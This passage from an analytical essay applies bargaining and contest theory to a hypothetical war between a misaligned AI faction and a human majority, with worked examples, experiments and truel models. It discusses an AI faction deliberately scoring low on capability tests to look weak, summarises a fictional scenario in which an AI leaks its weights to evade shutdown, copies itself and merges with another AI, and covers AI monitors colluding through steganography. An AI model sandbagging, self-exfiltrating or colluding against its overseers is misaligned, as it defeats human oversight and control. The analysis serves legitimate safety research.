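If the majority offers 40, both types accept and the majority keeps 60. If it offers 16, the weak type accepts and the majority keeps 84, but the strong type fights and the majority gets 40 on average. The two types are equally likely, so the lower offer is worth 62 to the majority on average. The majority therefore makes the lower offer and ends up at war half the time, although both sides would have done better than in that war with any division that gave the strong type more than 40 and less than 60. The strong type can't avoid war by announcing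 its strength, because the weak type would make the same claim to get the higher offer.

Goldstein puts more weight on disagreement about the odds. If the faction expects to win half the time and the majority expects to win 80 per cent of the time, the faction will insist on at least 40 units and the majority on at least 64. Together they demand at least 104 units, but only 100 are available. A small enough disagreement would still leave room for a deal.

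Both sides can reason well and still disagree in this way. In the two-type contest, the strong faction expects to win 57 per cent of the time and the majority expects to win 64 per cent. These chances add up to more than 100 per cent because the majority's estimate allows for the faction being weak. But the sides' expected gains from fighting, 0.33 and 0.46, add up to only 0.79, so both could still gain by dividing the prize instead. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism of this kind can't lead rational sides to war, but Slantchev and Tarar dispute this.

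### Pretending to be weak during a crisis

A strong side that may have to fight if bargaining fails wants to look strong while negotiating but weak on the battlefield. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models this dilemma. One side makes a demand, and its opponent accepts or rejects it. An opponent that rejects the demand can arm before the war begins, but arming is worthwhile only against a strong rival.

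Suppose a strong side would win 70 per cent of the time against an unarmed opponent and 40 per cent against an armed one, while a weak side would win 30 per cent and 20 per cent. War costs each side a twentieth of the prize, and arming costs the opponent a further fifth. The opponent will then arm only if it thinks the other side is more likely to be strong than weak.

In Slantchev's equilibrium, the weak side demands 55 per cent of the prize and the opponent accepts. The strong side can demand 65 per cent, but this reveals its strength, and the opponent arms and fights a third of the time. The strong side does equally well by pretending to be weak and demanding 55 per cent. If the opponent initially thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that its rival is strong, a strong side pretends to be weak one time in three.

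The strong side pretends to be weak less often when surprise gives it a greater advantage. If its chance of winning against an unarmed opponent rises from 70 to 80 per cent, it pretends only one time in six, because the opponent now arms on a weaker suspicion. If the strong side would rather fight even a prepared opponent than settle for the smaller demand, it pretends only when the opponent might reject that demand and go to war unprepared.

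Slantchev also solves a version in which both sides choose their effort, as in the two-type contest, but he assumes that the uninformed side is stronger than the turning point in Denter and colleagues' model. His result that a strong side wants to look weak in war therefore doesn't apply to a side strong enough to intimidate its opponent.

Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American commanders thought that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, but China had secretly moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. An open deployment might have deterred the American advance, but it would also have exposed the troops to air attack and given the Americans time to prepare. Slantchev acknowledges that his account leaves out domestic politics and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. The case therefore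 illustrates why a strong side might hide its forces, but it doesn't establish that China hid its troops for these reasons.

Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that a strong state can also set itself apart from weaker ones by deliberately fighting with a handicap that makes it less effective.

### Why AI capabilities may be hard to gauge

Goldstein expects information problems to be worse between AI and humanity than between states. He is considering AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. A test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. The fighting might be over information and computer networks, where biological weapons would be useless. AI systems also act on much shorter timescales, can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and make decisions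 in ways people struggle to interpret.

For these reasons, the outcome would be hard to predict, but uncertainty alone doesn't cause war. If neither side knew the odds and both estimated them at one in two, they could still agree on a division. A faction that had never fought a war might know little more about its chances than the majority does.

Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from people, and both sides may bluff. He also thinks that many people will insist on seeing AI systems as obedient tools and so treat victory as certain. In the bargaining example, a majority that felt certain of victory would demand at least 80 units. A weak faction could accept the remaining 20, but a strong one would fight.

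He proposes better tests of the capabilities that matter in a conflict, more research on interpreting AI systems, and war games that involve them. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse data more like humans do, so that the two sides' estimates are closer.

If such measurement revealed the faction's type in the bargaining example, the majority would offer 16 units to the weak type and 40 to the strong one, and both would accept. The majority's average outcome would rise from 62 to 72 units, and the faction would do as well as before.

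### When measurement backfires

This calculation assumes that measuring a side's strength doesn't change it. But an inspection that reveals what a side can do may also reveal where it is vulnerable, as an open deployment would have done for the Chinese troops. Suppose that if the strong faction proved its strength, the majority could prepare and cut the faction's chance of winning a war from 50 to 30 per cent. The majority would then need to offer the faction only 24 units, but the faction could expect 40 from keeping its strength secret and fighting, so it would refuse to be inspected. The majority also risks exposing its vulnerabilities if it publishes detailed tests of its own defences.

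If the sides are going to fight anyway, the majority may be better off not knowing the faction's type. In the two-type contest, the majority's expected gain is 0.459 when the type is hidden and 0.445 when the majority knows it and the faction is aware of this. Uncertainty makes the majority spend more against the weak type, which discourages that type from fighting. Denter and colleagues prove that the side whose strength is known prefers not to learn the other's type whenever it is above the turning point. But if the majority could learn the type without the faction realising, its expected gain would rise to 0.468. These differences are small compared with the 10 units out of 100 that measurement saves in the bargaining example, so the case for measurement is much stronger where a settlement is possible.

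A faction that wants to look weak also has a reason to do badly on any test it recognises. Slantchev warns against treating the lack of a costly signal as proof of weakness, and the same caution applies to a low test score. Measures that don't depend on the faction's cooperation, such as how much computing power it controls, are harder for it to distort, though they reveal little about its skill.

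Openness may put the majority at a disadvantage too. Slantchev argues that public debate makes it harder for democratic leaders to hide how resolute they are. In his model, an irresolute leader then gets worse terms, and a resolute one runs a greater risk of war to get the same terms. Goldstein points out that even complete information on both sides wouldn't guarantee peace, because each side must also trust the other to keep a bargain as their relative power changes.

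## Does an early win settle a series of battles?

A conflict between a faction and a majority might consist of many battles, with each side seeing the result of one before deciding how hard to fight the next. An early win changes what both sides stand to gain from continuing. A side has momentum if winning one battle makes it more likely to win the next. In these models, momentum comes from the discouragement effect, in which the side that is behind fights less hard because winning would now take too much effort.

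### Solving a series backwards

Suppose two equally strong sides fight up to three battles, and the first to win two gets a prize worth 1. In each battle, m is 1. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, solve this series by working backward from the last battle.

If each side has won once, the third battle is an ordinary contest over the whole prize. Each spends 0.25 and wins half the time, so reaching this battle is worth 0.25 to each side.

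In the second battle, the leader gets 1 if it wins and 0.25 if it loses, so it fights for the difference, 0.75. The trailing side gets 0.25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it fights for only 0.25. Their efforts, 0.141 and 0.047, are in the same ratio as these stakes, and the leader wins the second battle 75 per cent of the time. It also wins half of the series that go to a third battle, so its overall chance of winning the series is 87.5 per cent. If both sides always made equal efforts, the winner of the first battle would win the series 75 per cent of the time.

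The trailing side is as able as the leader and wants the prize just as much, but winning the second battle only takes it to a third, which will use up a lot of resources and which it may lose. After one battle, the leader can expect a net gain of 0.67 and the trailing side 0.02. This gap makes winning the first battle very valuable, so each side spends 0.164 on it.

In a long series, the winner of the first battle wins overall about 90 per cent of the time, and the first battle accounts for 56 per cent of each side's expected spending. After three straight defeats, the trailing side spends about one five-thousandth of what the leader does. Klumpp and Polborn use this to explain why American presidential candidates concentrate on the early primaries, the state elections that choose each party's nominee. In 1980, George Bush and Ronald Reagan each put about three quarters of their budgets into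 states that voted before 31 March, which had less than a fifth of the Republican delegates.

### Races, tugs-of-war and winning streaks

A best-of-three series is a race, in which the first side to reach a set number of wins takes the prize. In a tug-of-war, a side must lead by a set number of wins, so each defeat cancels an earlier victory. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit Harris and Vickers with laying the groundwork for both models in 1987. Deng, Fu and colleagues also consider a third rule, under which a side must win several battles in a row.

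The table compares these rules for two equal sides, with m = 1 and a prize of 1. Two straight wins are enough for victory under all three rules.

| Winning rule | First winner's chance in the second battle | First winner's chance of the prize | Both sides' expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins out of three | 75% | 87.5% | 0.64 |
| A lead of two wins | 81% | 91% | 0.63 |
| Two wins in a row | 67% | 75% | 0.68 |

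Under the last rule, the side that lost the first battle takes the lead if it wins the second, instead of drawing level. This gives it more reason to fight, so the first win matters less.

Deng and colleagues show that this difference grows in longer contests. In a tug-of-war, a side with a large enough lead is almost certain to win, even if it still needs many more victories. The other side gives up, so total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large a lead the rule requires. If a side must win many battles in a row, a short streak hardly changes its chances, because one defeat would erase the streak. Both sides keep fighting, and together they spend almost the full value of the prize.

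Random events that return a tug-of-war to its starting point have a similar effect if the required lead is large. Deng and colleagues compare these events to the changes in technology that ended the dominance of firms such as Nokia and Kodak. If new hardware made earlier gains useless, a faction and a majority could likewise keep fighting for much longer.

Konrad and Kovenock studied a tug-of-war in which the side that makes the larger effort always wins the battle. In their model, the sides concentrate their effort at a tipping point, and elsewhere one of them gives up. Suppose the first side to lead by two wins gets a prize that both value equally. When the sides are level, they fight so hard that neither expects any net gain. A side that falls one win behind can at best draw level again, where it expects no net gain, so it stops fighting, and the first battle settles the contest.

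The tipping point moves if the prize is worth 5 to the faction and 20 to the majority. The faction now gives up even when the sides are level, and both sides make a serious effort only if the faction is one win from victory.

### What makes momentum weaker or stronger

Individual battles may bring rewards of their own, such as a captured data centre. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) adds a prize for each battle to Klumpp and Polborn's model. When m is 1, a battle prize worth a quarter of the final prize lowers the leader's chance of winning the second battle from 75 to 62.5 per cent, because the trailing side now has something to gain even if it loses the series. Momentum disappears when the battle prize equals m/(2 − m) times the final prize. The battle prize must therefore match the final prize if m is 1, but a quarter of the final prize is enough if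 m is 0.4.

An early win also helps less when luck matters more. When m is 0.5, the two sides use up less of the prize's value fighting the third battle, so reaching it is worth more to the trailing side. The winner of the first battle wins the second 56 per cent of the time and the series 78 per cent of the time.

Whoever sets the rules can remove momentum by helping the side that is behind. Barbieri and Serena (2020), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, find that a designer who wants the most effort from two equal players would help the trailing side in this way. In the best-of-three example, both sides are equally likely to win the second battle if each unit of the trailing side's effort counts three times as much as the leader's.

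A fixed loss from taking part has the opposite effect. Suppose that each side loses 0.01 in every battle, however hard it fights. Reaching the third battle is then worth only 0.24, and the leader's chance of winning the second rises to 76 per cent. If the trailing side could avoid this loss by conceding before the battle, it would do so once the loss exceeded about 0.013. A majority that had to shut down important services during every battle could therefore give up after one defeat, even against an equally strong opponent.

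### Evidence from students and tennis players

Mago and colleagues tested their model on 108 students, who each played 20 best-of-three contests for a final prize of 100 tokens. The table shows efforts in the second round and how often the contest ended there, with the model's prediction first and the observed average second.

| Version | Leader's effort | Trailing player's effort | Ended after two rounds |
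|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, no battle prizes | 14.1 / 28.5 | 4.7 / 23.5 | 75% / 61% |
| m = 1, battle prizes of 25 | 22.0 / 37.0 | 13.2 / 28.1 | 63% / 58% |
| m = 0.4, battle prizes of 25 | 7.5 / 24.4 | 7.5 / 23.3 | 50% / 51% |

As the model predicts, leaders spent significantly more than trailing players in the first two versions but not in the third. But the discouragement effect was much weaker than predicted. In the version without battle prizes, the model predicted that players who lost the first round would cut their effort from 16.4 tokens to 4.7. They spent an average of 23.5 in the second round, slightly more than the first-round average of 22.2. The first winner took the prize about 80 per cent of the time, because 61 per cent of contests ended after two rounds and the third round was roughly even. That is closer to the 75 per cent expected without momentum than to the predicted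 87.5 per cent.

Some momentum could be psychological, if winning makes people more confident. Mago and colleagues found no sign of this. In the third round, where both players have the same incentives, the winner of the second round spent about the same as the loser. But their players bid tokens, which may leave little room for confidence to matter. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) used a task that required real work and found that an early success did affect later performance.

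Tennis players compete for much higher stakes. In *Testing Contest Theory*, Malueg and Yates (2010) used betting odds to find 351 best-of-three matches between equally skilled players. Only 36 per cent went to a third set, compared with the 50 per cent expected if every set were an even contest. The model gives the same figure when m is about 0.74. In a smaller sample of 125 matches that reached a third set, the winner of the second set was equally likely to win or lose the third.

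But these results don't prove that trailing players gave up. Suppose that one player in each match was in better form that day, in a way the odds didn't capture, and had a 76 per cent chance of winning any set. Then 36 per cent of matches would go to a third set even if nobody changed their effort. The winner of the second set would also win half of those third sets, because the player in better form would be equally likely to have won the first set or the second.

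*Willingness to fight on* (Liu, Lu and Salvo, 2021) provides stronger evidence that incentives matter. Liu, Lu and Salvo expected heat and air pollution to add a fixed burden to playing another set. In 591 women's tennis matches between similar players, 30 per cent of those played in hot or polluted conditions went to a third set, compared with 46 per cent of the others. If heat or pollution had simply made the players less evenly matched, first sets would probably have been shorter in poor conditions, but they were not.

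Confidence may still play some part. *Set-level Strategic and Psychological Momentum in Best-of-three-set Professional Tennis Matches* (Depken, Gandar and Shapiro, 2022) analysed 66,262 matches with a model that allows for unequal skill, and found that both incentives and psychology mattered.

Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) describes a study of primaries, the contests that inspired Klumpp and Polborn's model. Josh Clinton and two colleagues found that voters in the 2016 primaries did not switch to candidates because those candidates had won earlier states. Klumpp and Polborn's momentum comes from campaign spending, however, so the study doesn't directly test their model.

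### When the majority loses the first battle

The inequality between the majority and the faction changes how each responds to a defeat. Suppose they fight a best-of-three series with m = 1, for a prize worth 5 to the faction and 20 to the majority.

| Position | Faction's effort | Majority's effort | Faction wins the next battle | Faction wins the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first battle | 0.02 | 0.51 | 4% | 2% |
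| Faction ahead | 0.95 | 2.54 | 27% | 42% |
| One win each | 0.80 | 3.20 | 20% | 20% |
| Majority ahead | 0.005 | 0.19 | 3% | 0.5% |

The majority spends little on the first battle because the faction hardly fights. If the majority loses that battle, it spends five times as much and has a 58 per cent chance of winning the series. The faction is discouraged before the fighting begins, because the majority would respond so strongly that a first win would be worth little. The faction's chance of taking the prize is 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in a single battle. Klumpp and Polborn find that the stronger side is almost certain to win a long enough series.

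A side has to be considerably stronger than its rival to respond in this way. If its stake is twice its rival's, it spends about as much in the second battle after losing the first as it did in the first. Below that ratio it spends less, and an evenly matched side spends 71 per cent less.

One early defeat could lose the conflict for a majority whose members don't act together. Suppose nineteen members with stakes of 5 each lose the first battle to a faction with a stake of 5. If they fought as one, they would still win the series 90 per cent of the time. If each decided separately how much effort to contribute, and they shared the effort equally, they would win only 20 per cent of the time.

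These calculations assume that the majority loses no resources in the first battle and already knows how strong the faction is. After a surprising defeat, the majority might conclude that the faction is much stronger than it had thought. As in the contests with hidden strength, the majority would then fight harder if the faction seemed to be its equal, but might hold back if the faction seemed far stronger.

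### Fighting to postpone defeat

A side that expects to be destroyed if it loses might fight hardest when it is furthest behind. In *From Custer to Thermopylae*, Gelder (2014) finds such last stands in a race where the loser suffers a penalty and both sides care less about later outcomes. He also finds that the leader defends its lead if the other side threatens it.

The penalty encourages the trailing side to keep fighting only if it matters when the penalty arrives. Each battle that side wins then postpones the penalty, which gives it a reason to fight even with no real hope of winning the series. If timing didn't matter, an equal penalty for both sides would raise their stakes in the same proportion and leave the trailing side as discouraged as before.

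An extreme case shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose that the leader needs one more win to gain a prize worth 1, and the other side can only delay a defeat in which it would lose 4. Both value an outcome 10 per cent less for each battle of delay, and m is 1. The trailing side then spends about 46 per cent more than the leader and wins 59 per cent of the battles. On average, it survives until about the third battle. It outspends the leader whenever its loss from defeat would be more than about 2.4 times the leader's prize.

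A faction facing deletion has this motive, but its last stand may not be very effective. If the faction would lose 10 by being deleted and the majority would gain 40 from final victory, the faction wins only 16 per cent of these battles. It would fight even less if defeat meant storage instead of deletion. The majority could make a much stronger last stand. If the majority would lose 80 from its final defeat and the faction would gain 10, the majority would win 72 per cent of the battles it fought to delay that defeat, provided it still had the resources to fight.

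People don't follow this pattern very closely. Gelder and Kovenock (2015), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, compared contests with and without a penalty for losing. The theory predicts last stands with the penalty and surrender without it. Both occurred, at rates that depended on how much the penalty mattered, but the most common behaviour was escalation, which the theory didn't predict. A majority that expected a trailing opponent to surrender when the theory predicts could therefore be wrong, even if the opponent had nothing to gain by fighting on.

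## Can the weakest of three or more factions outlast the strong?

So far the faction has had a single opponent, though sometimes a poorly united one. A conflict over AI could have more sides, such as several misaligned factions with different goals, or rival blocs of countries that distrust each other as much as they distrust the AI. A weak side can then hope that the strong sides will weaken each other by fighting.

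### Missing on purpose

The simplest model of how the weakest might outlast the strong is the truel, a duel among three. In Futility Closet's (2010) version, Red hits its target one time in three, Black two times in three, and Gray every time. They fire in that order, with unlimited ammunition, until only one is left.

Red should fire into the air. If Red hit Black, Gray would shoot Red next. If Red hit Gray, Black would shoot first in the resulting duel and would win six times in seven. If Red misses on purpose, Black has to aim at Gray, who would otherwise shoot Black.

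Black hits Gray two thirds of the time. Red then has the first shot in a duel with Black. Red wins that duel with a probability x, which is the chance that it hits at once plus the chance that both miss and the duel starts again:

x = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) × x

This gives x = 3/7. If Black misses Gray, Gray shoots Black, and Red has one shot at Gray before Gray fires again. Red's overall chance of being the last survivor is therefore

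2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or about 40 per cent. Black's chance is 38 per cent and Gray's is 22 per cent. If Red aimed its first shot at Gray, its chance would fall to 31 per cent, and if it aimed at Black, to 26 per cent.

Red still has to win the last duel. If Red hit its target one time in twenty, firing into the air would still be its best choice, but it would survive only 6.5 per cent of the time.

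### How the rules change who survives

Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, explains that under any fixed firing order the weakest player misses on purpose until one rival is gone. In a version Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, the next shooter is chosen at random. The weakest player then does best to shoot at the strongest, because a hit no longer guarantees the remaining rival the next shot.

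Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, let everyone fire at once and found that the poorest marksman often has the best chance of survival. The table compares the three rules for hit rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The first two rows are Ferguson's figures, and the last row follows from the rules if each player fires at the stronger of its two opponents.

| Order of fire | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Strongest survives | Nobody survives |
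|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (average over who starts) | 48% | 19% | 33% | 0% |
| Random | 37% | 33% | 30% | 0% |
| Simultaneous | 69% | 8% | 11% | 12% |

But the weakest player can't be too weak. When the firing order is random, one of the conditions in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) is that the weakest player's hit rate must exceed about 41 per cent of the strongest's. Red's is only a third of Gray's, so in a random order Red would survive 29 per cent of the time, Black 33 per cent and Gray 38 per cent.

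Archetti also considers players who are harder to hit if they are better shots. Suppose each opponent's chance of hitting a player falls by 0.2 times that player's own hit rate. In the random-order row, the weakest player's chance of outlasting the others then falls from 37 to 30 per cent, and the strongest's rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent. A majority that is good at attacking computer systems is probably good at defending them too, so this modest change may matter a lot.

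The outcome also depends on ammunition. D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed truels in 1997, and *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises their results for players who never miss. If each player has one bullet and the order is fixed, the first player fires into the air, one of the others shoots the other, and two players survive. If ammunition is unlimited, nobody wants to fire first, because a player who shoots one rival can then be shot by the other, so all three may survive.

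A known last round removes this restraint. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, assume that each player wants first to survive and then to have as few other survivors as possible. With perfect shots and a fixed number of rounds greater than one, exactly one player survives if they take turns, and none survives if they fire together. If they take turns and each player dislikes one opponent more than the other, a player whose two opponents dislike each other more than they dislike that player will be the survivor. When they fire together, an agreement not to shoot could save all three, but the players would need someone to enforce it.

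The two stronger players can also hold their fire and leave the weakest to act. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes this equilibrium in a game where everyone gets nothing if all three pass in a row, so the weakest can't simply wait. The equilibrium requires the two stronger players to move before the weakest, and the game also has the usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other. A faction content with a long stalemate would not be under this pressure to act.

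### Staying out of a three-way contest

In a contest, a side's effort works against every rival at once. When m is 1, its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the others' efforts add up to T, its first small unit of effort raises that chance by 1/T, so it takes part only if V/c, the value it places on the prize divided by its cost per unit of effort, exceeds T.

Two rivals that each value the prize at 1, with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, spend 0.25 each. A third side with the same cost stays out if it values the prize at less than 0.5. If it values the prize at 0.6, it would take part but win only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent against one rival alone.

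In both this withdrawal and Red's deliberate miss, the weakest side leaves the others to fight. But a side that withdraws gives up the prize, whereas Red expects to fight whoever is left and benefits from waiting because a rival is eliminated first.

In the running example, suppose that the majority splits into two hostile blocs with 47.5 units each, and that all three sides fight over everything they produce, with m at 1. Each bloc spends 24.8 units on arms, and the faction again spends all 5 of its units. The faction's success falls from 22.4 per cent against a united majority to 9.2 per cent, because the arms the blocs build against each other also work against the faction. Its income falls from 17.4 units to 4.2, less than it would have earned in peace. The blocs' combined income also falls, from 60.3 units to 41.3.

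If the blocs ignore the faction until they have finished fighting each other, each spends 23.75 units and the winner takes the 47.5 that remain. The faction, with its 5 units intact, then fights the winner and succeeds 31 per cent of the time. Its average income is 11.2 units, because the first war has used up much of the prize. The faction would prefer this to facing a united majority if it wanted control, but not if it wanted resources.

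A split among the strong factions helps the weak side if weapons can be aimed at one enemy and the war removes a rival, but hurts it if the same effort protects against everyone. For example, a missile pointed at another country may do nothing to stop a misaligned AI, but better security at a data centre keeps out both spies and escaped software.

### Why join an alliance?

Two weaker sides might combine against a third. Skaperdas found in a 1998 paper on alliances that, when the sides' strengths are fixed, an alliance benefits its members only if fighting has increasing returns, which in the ratio form means that m is above 1. Suppose three sides each have one unit of effort. If each fights alone, each wins a third of the time. If two join and divide their winnings equally, each gets on average a third of the prize when m is 1 and 40 per cent when m is 2.

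A small faction can be a valuable ally under this condition. If the two blocs of 47.5 units and the faction of 5 each commit everything, m is 3 and there are no alliances, each bloc wins almost exactly half the time and the faction almost never wins. If the faction joins one bloc, their side wins 57 per cent of the time. The blocs would gain almost nothing by uniting against the faction, because it is no threat to them in this contest. Each bloc therefore has a reason to seek an alliance with the faction and to worry that the other bloc will form one.

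Effort is usually a choice, however, and Joan Esteban and József Sákovics pointed out in 2003 that allies who must later divide the prize have less to fight for. Suppose that three equal sides value a prize at 1 and m is 1. Fighting alone, each expects to gain 0.11 after subtracting its effort. If two ally and know they will divide the prize peacefully, each still expects 0.11, while the outsider's expected gain rises to 0.44. If the allies will instead fight each other after winning, victory is worth only 0.25 to each. They then make so little effort that the outsider wins 80 per cent of the time, and each ally's expected gain falls to 0.03. This loss of effort adds to the ordinary free-riding within any coalition.

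The next table applies the same reasoning to two blocs that each value a prize at 20 and a faction that values it at 5.

| What the blocs do | Faction's chance of winning | Each bloc's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fight each other as well as the faction | 0% | 5.0 |
| Ally and divide the prize peacefully | 33% | 5.6 |
| Ally but fight over the prize afterwards | 50% | 1.9 |
| Ally for a benefit that both enjoy in full | 20% | 14.4 |

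In the first row, the faction stays out because the blocs' rivalry makes competing take too many resources. If the blocs ally, the faction can compete again, and the blocs do worst when both expect the alliance to break down. Safety from a misaligned AI is closer to the last row, since one bloc's safety need not reduce the other's. Problems arise if the blocs are also considering who will own the captured computing power.

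Alliances are still common, and in 2009 Konrad and Kovenock offered limited budgets as one explanation. Suppose that the larger effort always wins, the prize is worth 1, and no side can put more than 0.1 into any one fight. Three separate sides each put in 0.1 and expect to gain 0.23. Two allies who each put in slightly more than 0.05 are certain to beat the third. Even if they then spend 0.1 each fighting over the prize, each expects to gain about 0.35. The limit lets the allies beat the outsider and keeps them from spending as much as the prize is worth on fighting each other.

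In the models Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey, stable alliances reduce total spending on conflict even when their members go on to fight among themselves. In the example with three equal sides, it falls from 0.67 to 0.30. If members could commit in advance to a way of sharing, a single alliance of everyone would be best overall, and nothing would be spent on conflict. But because managing disputes inside an alliance uses resources, they find that this universal alliance is generally not the efficient outcome.

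### Several misaligned factions

Misaligned AI systems need not share goals. If a majority faces two misaligned factions, both may target the majority without agreeing to. In Shubik's truel, a three-way duel, suppose the majority is four times as accurate as either faction. It would win 80 per cent of duels against one faction alone. But each faction would rather be left facing the other faction than the majority, so both aim at the majority, which then wins only 53 per cent of the time.

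An agreement between the factions could be less effective than this. Suppose two factions each value a prize at 5, the majority values it at 20, and the contest has m = 1. If the two factions act separately, one or the other wins 22 per cent of the time. If they ally and divide the prize, they win 11 per cent of the time, or 6 per cent if they expect to fight each other over it. If they could merge into a single system whose victory gave each of them the full 5, they would win 33 per cent of the time. Their chances therefore depend more on how well they can bind themselves to an agreement than on whether they talk to each other.

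### A scenario with mergers and a treaty

AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a merger in a fictional scenario. Three American companies begin 2027 within a month of one another in the AI race. One of them builds Agent-4, whose goals conflict with its makers'. Expecting to be shut down, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so reaches Deep-1, a misaligned system that already largely runs China's leading AI company. The two agree to a "corporate merger", mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of both so that neither can betray the other.

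The humans combine forces too. Two of the American companies merge, with the smaller one's shareholders receiving 40 per cent. The American government has Agent-4 and a rival system, Elara-3, test each other's alignment, and then orders Agent-4 to be shut down. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. It chooses a strategy that helps with both routes it sees to its goals, taking over the world or making a deal for future resources. These governments are like the bloc that gains from a small but useful ally.

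*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* ends with a treaty. According to a reader's comment on the forum version, Agent-4 may use at most 25 per cent of the resources in space, Deep-1's successor at most 50 per cent, and the rest is for humans. A new superintelligence called Consensus-1 enforces the division.

This outcome requires binding promises, which the basic conflict models rule out. Shareholders who don't receive their 40 per cent can go to court, but no court can enforce a deal between the two AI systems. Mixing their copies might discourage betrayal, but one system could still hide a flaw in the merged entity or outgrow its partner. The treaty needs an enforcer that all sides trust, and they would have to cooperate to build one before they had any protection.

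One reader of AI Futures' post points out that the misaligned systems would have to prove their strength to get a good deal while hiding the weapons that give them that strength. The same reader asks why other countries would sign a treaty whose enforcer they don't know about. The scenario is more useful as an illustration of the assumptions a settlement needs than as evidence that AI systems would reach one. AI Futures also doesn't present 2027 as its median forecast, and says the story depends more on how fast AI improves than on when the improvement begins.

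### Conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a more general account. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, systems cooperate when people need them to compete.

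Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each AI system with its own user or developer doesn't prevent conflict, because those people may have opposing interests. Two rival blocs could each have a perfectly obedient AI and still fight the resource-intensive three-way contest described above, and their systems might even fight it more efficiently.

Collusion is the danger for a majority that relies on AI systems to watch one another. In the AI Futures scenario, officials isolate the copies of Agent-4 and Elara-3 that test each other, to stop them from colluding with their wider groups. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a risk for safety schemes that set AI systems against each other. They say it can take the form of steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text or data.

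They also treat commitment as both a remedy and a risk. Systems may miss deals that would benefit everyone if they can't make credible promises, but they may use the same ability to make threats. The proposals they list include limits on the power to commit as well as tools for building trust, such as letting agents inspect each other's workings. The majority's choice depends on who would use these tools. They could help two misaligned factions merge, but the majority would also need some of them to offer either faction a credible settlement.

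## Where do one-shot models mislead?

A promise to settle is hard to trust partly because the sides will meet again. Most of the models so far cover only a single contest, in which both sides choose their efforts at the same time. Dropping these assumptions improves the predicted outcome for the faction in some cases and for the majority in others.

### Arming in order to bargain

Two sides can arm without fighting. In a model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, each side first chooses how much to arm, and then the two negotiate over what they have produced. Either can break off the talks and go to war, so neither will accept less than it expects to get from war. Arms therefore determine the terms of the settlement and also enforce it, because a side that broke the deal would face an armed opponent.

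If war would destroy some of the output, a settlement saves it, and the sides have this surplus to divide. If they divide all the output in proportion to their chances of winning, they arm exactly as much as they would for a war. If they split the surplus equally instead, each side gets what it could expect from war plus half the surplus. That half doesn't depend on a side's share of the arms, so arming brings in less. With m at 1 and a war that would destroy a fifth of output, sides with 40 and 60 units would each spend 22.2 on arms instead of 25.

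The table applies the equal split to the faction with 5 units and the majority with 95. The faction still commits everything.

| Output that war would destroy | Majority's effort under settlement | Incomes under settlement (faction / majority) | Average incomes in war (faction / majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 17.4 / 60.3 | 17.4 / 60.3 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 22.9 / 56.1 | 13.9 / 48.2 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 31.6 / 50.1 | 8.7 / 30.1 |

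The more destructive war is, the better the faction does in the talks, because it receives half of the output that peace saves, although the majority produced all of it. This result depends on equal bargaining power. If the majority could make a single final offer, and war would destroy a fifth of output, the faction would get only 16 units and the majority 64.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also report that Anbarci and colleagues compared bargaining rules and found that the sides arm less when the rule depends less on what each would get from war. A norm against making threats can therefore save resources even if nobody enforces it.

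### When heavier arms do more damage

In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo let the damage from war grow with the amount of arms, rather than assuming that war destroys a fixed fraction of output. They find that fighting can then be better for both sides than settling.

Suppose two sides have 50 units each, m is 1, and war destroys 0.02 times the square of their total spending on arms. If they expect to settle in proportion to their chances of winning, each spends 25 on arms and ends with 25. If they expect to fight, each spends only 13.7, because more arms would make the war more destructive. The war destroys 15 units, and each side ends with 28.8 on average.

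But with so few arms, the two sides could settle and have 36.3 each. Chang and Luo rule this out by assuming that each side chooses its arms and decides whether to fight at the same time. If the sides can talk after arming, they no longer have a reason to fight. Chang and Luo also cite a 2014 experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which conflict was rarer when damage depended on arms.

This kind of damage favours the faction. With the same damage formula, the majority would cut its effort from 17.4 units to 12.6, while the faction would still commit all 5 of its units. The faction's success would rise from 22 to 28 per cent and its average income from 17.4 to 21.6 units.

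### Fighting now to be rid of a rival

A side can also gain from war because it removes an opponent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) show in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that this can lead to war even when both sides are well informed. Their later survey includes a simple two-period version.

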